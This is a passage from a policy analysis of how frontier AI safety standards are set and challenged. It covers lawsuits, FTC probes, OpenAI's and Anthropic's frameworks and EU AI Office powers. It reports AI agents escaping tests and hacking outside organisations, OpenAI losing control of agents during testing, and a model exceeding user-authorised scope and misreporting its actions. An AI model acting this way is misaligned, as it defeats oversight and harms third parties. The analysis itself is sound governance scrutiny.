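| For what remedy? | Changed practices, penalties and surrendered profits | A halt to new frontier models | None so far |

California's suit, filed on 16 November, is mostly about whether OpenAI was honest and applied existing standards. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised secure testing environments and robust monitoring, but broke its own internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. A court can judge such claims by comparing what the company promised with what it did.

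The public nuisance claim goes further, because OpenAI could have kept every promise and still endangered the public. California courts ask whether an interference with public rights is substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing the harm against the conduct's usefulness. A judge who reached that question would have to decide how much protection is enough, and so would help set a standard.

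OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is partly an argument about what baseline the company should be judged against. US courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

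Even a state can struggle to get information. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In his complaint against the company, Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but otherwise supplied mainly public material and redacted messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has been transparent and engaged constructively with the office. The case was a week old, and no court had ruled on it, when The News International published *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) on 23 November.

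The nonprofits, which sued on 12 November, contest the standard itself. They argue that companies may not keep building systems that nobody can reliably control and that could cause a catastrophe. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

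The groups must first show that they may sue. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must have lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms that AI models threaten. This may be enough, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, provided it didn't spend them on the lawsuit.

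The remedy the groups seek is a bigger obstacle. They want a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, which amounts to deciding how much catastrophic risk the industry may take. California courts can decline to grant such orders when a case would require them to decide complex policy questions that a legislature or agency is better placed to handle. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

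The FTC has not accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law. The agency began its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In mid-October, it sent each company more than 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

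The deception part of the inquiry concerns honesty. The unfairness part is closer to a safety standard, because federal law defines an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The FTC would have to weigh the injury against the benefits itself before bringing an unfairness case. The public has no right to take part in the investigation, so people who think the agency is asking the wrong questions can't make it ask different ones.

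Challenges based on honesty are probably the easiest to win, but they could encourage companies to promise less, because critics can enforce a precise published threshold much more easily than a promise to act "responsibly". The nonprofits' use of executives' warnings could similarly make executives less candid. A legal duty to publish a safety framework, such as the one in California's SB 53, reduces this problem, provided that a vague framework doesn't satisfy it.

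### The costs of allowing challenges

A right to challenge can delay protection as well as improve it. By 1990, two decades after Congress created the programme that covered vinyl chloride, the EPA had set limits for only seven hazardous air pollutants. Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, blamed problems with the programme on a basic dispute about which factors the agency could consider and how much risk was acceptable. Congress then listed 189 pollutants and told the EPA to first set limits based on what good equipment could achieve and later review the remaining risk.

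Delay is a bigger problem for AI because developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 only a few months after Mythos Preview, whereas the vinyl chloride dispute lasted more than ten years. A lawsuit about one model could easily end after everyone has stopped using it. It makes more sense to challenge a threshold that the developer will also apply to its next model. Short deadlines also help. Under the Clean Air Act, challengers generally have 60 days to ask a court to review a new rule.

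While a challenge is pending, the public bears the risk if the model stays available, and the developer and its customers lose out if a judge suspends its release, even if the developer later wins. California judges deciding whether to order a temporary halt weigh the challenger's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Like the earlier calculation of when to withhold a model, this depends on how bad the judge thinks each mistake would be. A court that finds a safety limit badly justified can also leave it in force while the agency corrects its reasoning, so that a successful challenge doesn't leave people unprotected.

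People can also challenge safety measures in court. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown in AI development, which they said made their subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That distinction is reasonable, since rivals could use safety as a pretext for limiting competition. But the threat of such a suit could discourage companies from agreeing on a stricter standard.

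Screening can deter weak or tactical cases. In England, anyone who wants a judge to review a public decision must first show that the case is arguable. Making the loser pay the winner's legal costs is another deterrent, but it frightens small charities much more than large companies. England therefore normally caps what losing environmental claimants pay at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. A similar combination could work for AI, with an early check on the merits of the case and a cap on costs for challengers who have no commercial interest in the result.

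The hardest risk to limit is the disclosure of dangerous details. To argue that Anthropic marked a virus protocol wrongly, an expert would need to see the protocol, which could help somebody make the virus. Courts can restrict documents to named lawyers and experts, or hear part of a case in private. In some British national security cases, a specially cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. But after seeing the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that party without permission, so the advocate may never learn of an innocent explanation or a mistake that only the party could point out.

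Much of a normative standard, including the assumptions behind a threshold, can be public without that risk, and a cleared expert can check the protocols. If a developer says even these assumptions are too dangerous to publish, a judge or regulator who can see the full file should decide whether that is true.

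## How AI companies set and apply their own standards

Developers write most of the normative standard for frontier AI themselves, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangers the company tests for, the capability thresholds it watches, and what it will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI added a new framework in 2026, and Anthropic rewrote its own. Both companies explain their thresholds in detail but give no figure for how much risk they accept.

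### OpenAI's tiers and its idea of acceptable risk

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. The older *Preparedness Framework* is a voluntary policy, while the *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in 2026, is meant to satisfy new rules in California and the European Union. In the newer framework, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, it starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe only under the newer framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its definitions may differ.

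The 2026 framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For the first three, OpenAI sorts models into tiers according to what they can do:

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps about as much as public resources, or assists with known methods | Offers little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Handles multi-step tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
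| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

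For its second biological tier, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Help that novices could already get from 2023 chatbots can therefore still count towards this tier. Anthropic's current policy compares models with the best AI of 2023, but only in its threshold for novel weapons. Its threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons has no stated baseline year.

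OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation, so no threshold for it applies before a model's release. The company calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves.

OpenAI sets pass marks for its tests in advance, but it doesn't decide whether a model has reached a tier by scores alone. It makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which can include expert testing and doubts about the tests. This is sensible, because tests can mislead, and OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. But an outsider with all the scores still can't work out what OpenAI should have decided, or show that it decided wrongly.

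The bigger gap is at the next step, where OpenAI may release a model if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" after allowing for safety margins. The framework doesn't define those levels, so it has capability thresholds but no risk acceptance criterion. OpenAI does require a written justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, but nobody has to sign it. The requirement is still useful, and few of the regulators' decisions described earlier came with anything like it.

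### Who decides at OpenAI

An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The 2026 framework doesn't name who then approves a model, but refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version of that appendix, the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

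In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The safety committee stayed with the nonprofit. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release. It can therefore change a decision if it learns of the problem in time.

The 2026 framework gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for EU purposes and makes the company's legal department responsible for overseeing changes to the framework. OpenAI presents important changes to the safety committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval. It publishes the changes with reasons within 30 days.

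OpenAI's framework has no procedure for recording dissent. If half of the Safety Advisory Group opposed a release, the company could write its justification without mentioning their opposition. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts but doesn't have to.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One examined whether the model stayed within the scope users had authorised, and the other examined how it reported its own actions.

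This "bar" is hard to match to anything in the 2026 framework because the tiers describe a model's capabilities, and Astra's problem was how it tended to behave. A model can be well below the top tier for loss of control and still mislead its users about finished work.

Jain's explanation suggests that the previous model was at least part of the baseline. A rule that each model must behave no worse than the last would prevent a company from accepting a little more risk with every release. But it wouldn't show that the earlier model was safe enough. If the old model misreported its actions in 2% of tasks and the new one did so in 3%, the company would withhold the new one but still wouldn't have explained why 2% is acceptable.

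Jain explained the decision publicly, and under the 2025 appendix the chief executive or a delegate would have made it. Outsiders could check very little. OpenAI commits to publishing details of its assessments when a model launches. Astra never launched, so the framework didn't oblige the company to release the model's scores or the standard they failed to meet. The public therefore learns most about the models that pass. A near miss would be at least as informative, because it would show roughly where the company sets its standard.

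Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The two views are compatible because the discretion that let OpenAI hold back Astra would also let it release a model that other people consider too dangerous.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise.

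Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security that would defeat even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses of its models, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

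Anthropic's main reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

Critics worried about losing clear thresholds for stopping. Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, told *TIME* that without them, danger might increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Another weakness of the collective-action argument is that every company can make it at once. If they all wait for the others to adopt the stricter standard, none of them will adopt it.

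Anthropic kept some limits on its use of the argument. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal risk is small given rivals' models. It also promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic decides whether it is clearly ahead, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell.

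Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but an April revision made explicit that it can still do so whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A voluntary pause protects people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts, but the company can end it on its own terms.

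### Who approves Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each one, the company has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. That explanation is closer to a stated value judgment than anything OpenAI's framework requires.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide what the company will develop or deploy. They have to send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only after they have decided. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

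If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the order changes, and the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. This is a good place for an extra check, since a company under commercial pressure will find the argument that "others are doing it too" attractive.

An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is "highly capable" and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic promises an outside review once that threshold is met, without mentioning redactions. Since April, the trust has been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. It had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, as the blogger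 thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic's written rules for handling dissent are better than OpenAI's. Internal criticism reaches the board, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously. But the company doesn't have to publish its employees' objections. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is the company's own model and a poor substitute for a human dissenter.

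The same report shows that a company can be candid about its failures. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have stopped Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so nobody reviewed suspicious requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

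When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it classed 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing, so the lapse may have done little harm. But Anthropic had published its February Risk Report in the middle of those eleven months. Outsiders who read about its safeguards could not discover that the safeguards were switched off for some users. The public found out because Anthropic chose to look and reported what it found.

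### A threshold that moved

The threshold for automated AI research is the best example of Anthropic writing, revising and applying a standard. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI capabilities has doubled in speed and AI could plausibly be the reason.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a 9-fold gain each year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would be a much lower threshold, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

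Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. The July version excludes a case in which AI speeds up research but the overall rate of progress stays the same. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual rate and AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. The company explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend may well continue as before.

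That argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published it. But the timing is awkward, because the revision took effect on 8 July and the August Risk Report assessed the company's models as of 15 July, a week later.

In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

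In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements can both be true, Zinner points out, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

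The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly affects anyone's safety, but it can determine whether an outside review is compulsory, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, which would have been difficult to make with an estimate just below 2. Under the current policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is, so when the result is in doubt, Anthropic can carry on as before.

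METR's work shows that outsiders can influence the process. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim in the February report that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic planned changes, and METR (2026) published an updated review that took them into account.

But Anthropic also controlled what METR could tell the public. The company could veto publication of a review of another part of the August report, although it made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It used its powers much more heavily in November, when it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's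 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This may be true, and publishing instructions for faster AI research probably wouldn't improve safety, but readers have to trust METR's judgment where they can't examine the evidence.

### Google DeepMind and a study of twelve frameworks

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model that reaches one of the levels for misuse needs a safety case before general release, and an "appropriate" governance body inside the company decides whether the case is adequate. The framework does not name an individual who must answer for that decision. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind sets no numerical limit on the risk it will accept.

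*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Lily Stelling and colleagues in December 2025, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

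Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. The researchers wanted companies to state the highest probability they would accept for a harm of a given severity, but the companies generally had not. Most also had not specified a capability at which they would pause development.

The scores help identify what companies have left out of their frameworks, but they are less useful for comparing how safe the companies are, because a grader can assess only the written frameworks. When the study came out, Anthropic's biological filters had been off for its contractors for about seven months, and nobody could have learned this from its framework. A company could also raise its score by adopting a numerical limit it cannot credibly measure.

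The researchers had to make their own value judgments when choosing and weighting the criteria. Someone who thinks numerical estimates of AI risk are mostly guesswork would give a company less credit for setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's new framework, so they don't apply to either company's current rules.

### Expertise, speed and self-judgment

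Companies have a serious argument for setting their own standards. They know their models best, and detailed rules go out of date quickly. Anthropic once required a full round of tests every three months, but found that its teams were rushing to test often instead of improving the tests. It also stopped asking its board to approve evaluations in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too frequently. If a regulator had set these rules and needed two years to amend them, the company might have had to keep running obsolete tests.

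This argument is strongest for the technical parts of an evaluation. Anthropic's engineers are well placed to decide how to get the best performance out of a model, or when a test has become too easy. The argument doesn't extend to deciding how much danger other people should accept.

The people who apply a standard also don't have to be the ones who amend it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also approve the reports that apply it. The board must approve the changes after consulting the trust, which is a real check, but everyone involved is part of the company's own governance. At OpenAI, executives can propose changes to the framework, and the chief executive has the final say on releases.

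thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a developer will rewrite the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects the reverse, that a company will act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but falls short of the written line. On this view, the frameworks describe how careful people currently intend to behave, and they restrain nobody who has changed their mind. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for doing it when a decision is pending.

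Anthropic's record in 2026 partly supports him. The company revised its research threshold shortly before applying it, as a critic would predict. Four months later it announced that it had met the revised threshold, which a company determined to avoid that conclusion would not have done. Anthropic plausibly acted in good faith both times, but outsiders shouldn't have to rely on its good faith.

Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The frameworks cover what developers are willing to do, but only an outside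 body with legal authority can require them to hold a model back.

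## What laws and regulators require of AI developers

The European Commission has had the legal power to take a frontier AI model off the market since August 2026. California has required the largest developers to publish and follow their own safety rules since January. Both let the developer decide how much risk to accept, but require it to put that decision in writing.

| | European Union | California |
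|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the acceptable level of risk? | The developer | The developer |
| Who must write it down? | The developer, with a justification | The developer, though it can describe its approach in general terms |
| Who may reject it? | The Commission's AI Office, but the law gives it no figure to apply | Nobody under this law, if the developer is honest and follows its own rules |
| What does the public see? | A summary, where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk | The developer's framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |

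### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly those serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which was published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not signed the Code but must still comply with the Act.

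The part that matters most here is Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For each systemic risk, the developer has to:

1. define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached;
2. describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable;
3. justify why using them in this way keeps the risk acceptable;
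4. apply them with a safety margin, to allow for flawed tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail;
5. go ahead only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable.

The third step, defending the thresholds, is close to what Buhl and colleagues wanted from a safety case. But the Code sets no maximum probability for any harm. The safety margin only has to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. One developer could accept a 1-in-100 chance of a catastrophe each year and another a 1-in-10,000 chance, and both could complete all five steps.

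The Code is stricter about form. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these risks, developers can't replace the tiers with another kind of criterion. OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation is hard to reconcile with this rule, unless the company has given the AI Office more than it published.

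Commitment 8 is about who is responsible inside the company. A developer can satisfy it by dividing responsibility among four roles. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. An executive who doesn't run research or products monitors how they manage those risks. A board committee oversees the whole process, and an internal auditor or similar official tells the board whether it is adequate. NASA has a somewhat similar separation between safety officials and programme managers.

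None of the four roles explicitly includes choosing how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could fill every role and still attribute its criteria to a corporate "we". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, focuses on the division of roles because developers most need clarification there, and includes a detailed checklist for them.

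### What the AI Office and the public receive

A developer must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, with no redactions except those required by national security law. In the report, the developer must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would fail. OpenAI's promise to write such a justification closely follows this part of the Code. The developer must also describe how it decided to go ahead, whether outsiders influenced the decision, and how it scored its tests. It must include at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test so that officials can judge the scoring themselves.

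The Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it before the release. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it first sends an interim version.

The public gets much less information, because developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions. The Code mentions surveys and community consultations as ways to gather information about a risk, but these are optional and give nobody outside the company a vote on the acceptance criteria. The Code also doesn't require developers to report dissent among their experts.

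Even the AI Office could miss some value judgments. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes one in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused to do a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures, so the scoring rule could determine whether it reaches a tier. OpenAI chose the more cautious rule, but a reader could easily mistake that choice for a technical detail.

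Martino Lena argues that a general instruction to disclose acceptance criteria doesn't cover choices like this one. That is a little too pessimistic, because developers have to report how they scored their tests and keep a record of key decisions in case the Office asks. Her stronger point is that nobody has to identify these choices as value judgments. An official reading hundreds of pages of methods may not notice which choices another company could reasonably have made differently.

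### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the EU's scientific panel can prompt the office to act by sending an alert. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

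Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask for everything that a developer's own employees can use when it evaluates a model, including the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do. This is much stronger access than METR or any other evaluator gets by agreement with a company. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it has to consider whether they had a contract with any developer in at least the previous twelve months.

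When there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, as long as it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. In a case that may end in a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask to see the file. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, that company can give its views before the Commission drops the case. The rules on closing a case don't give this right to members of the public, who bear much of the risk.

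The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce that risk. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

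It is unclear from these accounts whether the Office has asked any developer to defend its acceptance criteria. The questions about systemic risk may well have touched on them, but the topics Virkkunen listed are mostly about whether a company's precautions work, which is easier to establish than whether it accepts too much risk.

The first big case may also depend on whether the AI Act covers testing before release. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The agents escaped from tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research prevents the AI Office from regulating such testing. Signatories to the Code promise to manage risks during development as well as after release, but a voluntary code can't give the Office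 powers it doesn't have under the Act. If the lawyers are right, the standard for what a developer may safely test would remain largely up to the developer until it releases the model.

If the Office decided that a developer's criteria were too lax, it would have to argue that the developer had failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risk, and it would need its own view of how much risk is too much. In the *Pfizer* case, an EU court said that political institutions should make this kind of choice. Politicians have not made it here, so officials would have to make it during a dispute with a particular company. EFSA was in a similar position with honey bees until it asked ministers to choose a limit.

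Staffing is another constraint. According to Soares, the Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. They also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules, so a small team might still be able to examine the most important criteria closely if it chose to.

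### How much testing is proportionate?

EU law also limits what the Office can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, an EU measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) try to apply these three tests to AI evaluations. Several of them work at the AI Office, although they wrote in a personal capacity, and the article draws on workshops the Office organised.

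An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest checking whether it is realistic, can detect meaningful changes in a model's ability, is specific to the risk, and uses rigorous measurements.

An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes money, staff time, computing power and intrusion into the developer's business. Suppose test A costs €10,000 and catches 60% of dangerous models, test B costs €100,000 and catches 80%, and test C costs €150,000 and catches 75%. Test C is unnecessary because B catches more and costs less. But this criterion doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because B catches more and A costs less.

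That choice is part of the last test, balance, which is whether the burden clearly outweighs the information gained. The answer depends partly on how dangerous the model seems and how large the developer is.

The article's example is an attacker who uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Mougan and colleagues compare three ways of testing for this ability:

- **HonestCyberEval** is cheap and gives the model strong hints about where the flaws are. A model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous in this way, but success proves little.
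- **BountyBench** is closer to the work of real security experts and can show at what stage a model fails, but it takes more effort to set up.
- **CyberGym** covers the most flaws and gives the most reliable statistics, and appears to be the most expensive.

All three pass the necessity test, because each offers a level of effectiveness that the others can't match at a lower cost. The paper suggests that a regulator might start with the cheap test and require the others only if there are signs of higher risk. This makes sense, since it reserves the most expensive work for the models that most need it. But somebody still has to decide how clear a failure on the cheap test must be before the developer can stop testing.

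Mougan and colleagues openly accept this, writing that choosing the right balance "requires a scientifically grounded normative judgment". Somebody must make a similar judgment earlier, when the evidence is unclear, about whether two tests differ enough in effectiveness to matter. Mougan and colleagues want more research so that regulators rely less on such judgments. Research could rule out more options like test C, but it can't determine how many missed dangers would justify saving €90,000.

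The article leaves this judgment to the regulator, in practice officials at the AI Office. But under the Code the developer first chooses its own tests, so its judgment will usually prevail unless the Office objects. The article cites the *Technische Universität München* case to support officials' discretion on technical questions, but in that case the discretion came with a duty to give reasons. If the Office decides that a cheap test is enough, it should therefore explain which errors it was prepared to risk. The principle of proportionality is a good structure for that explanation, but it mainly protects developers from excessive demands, and the public also needs protection from too little testing.

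### California's "trust but verify" law

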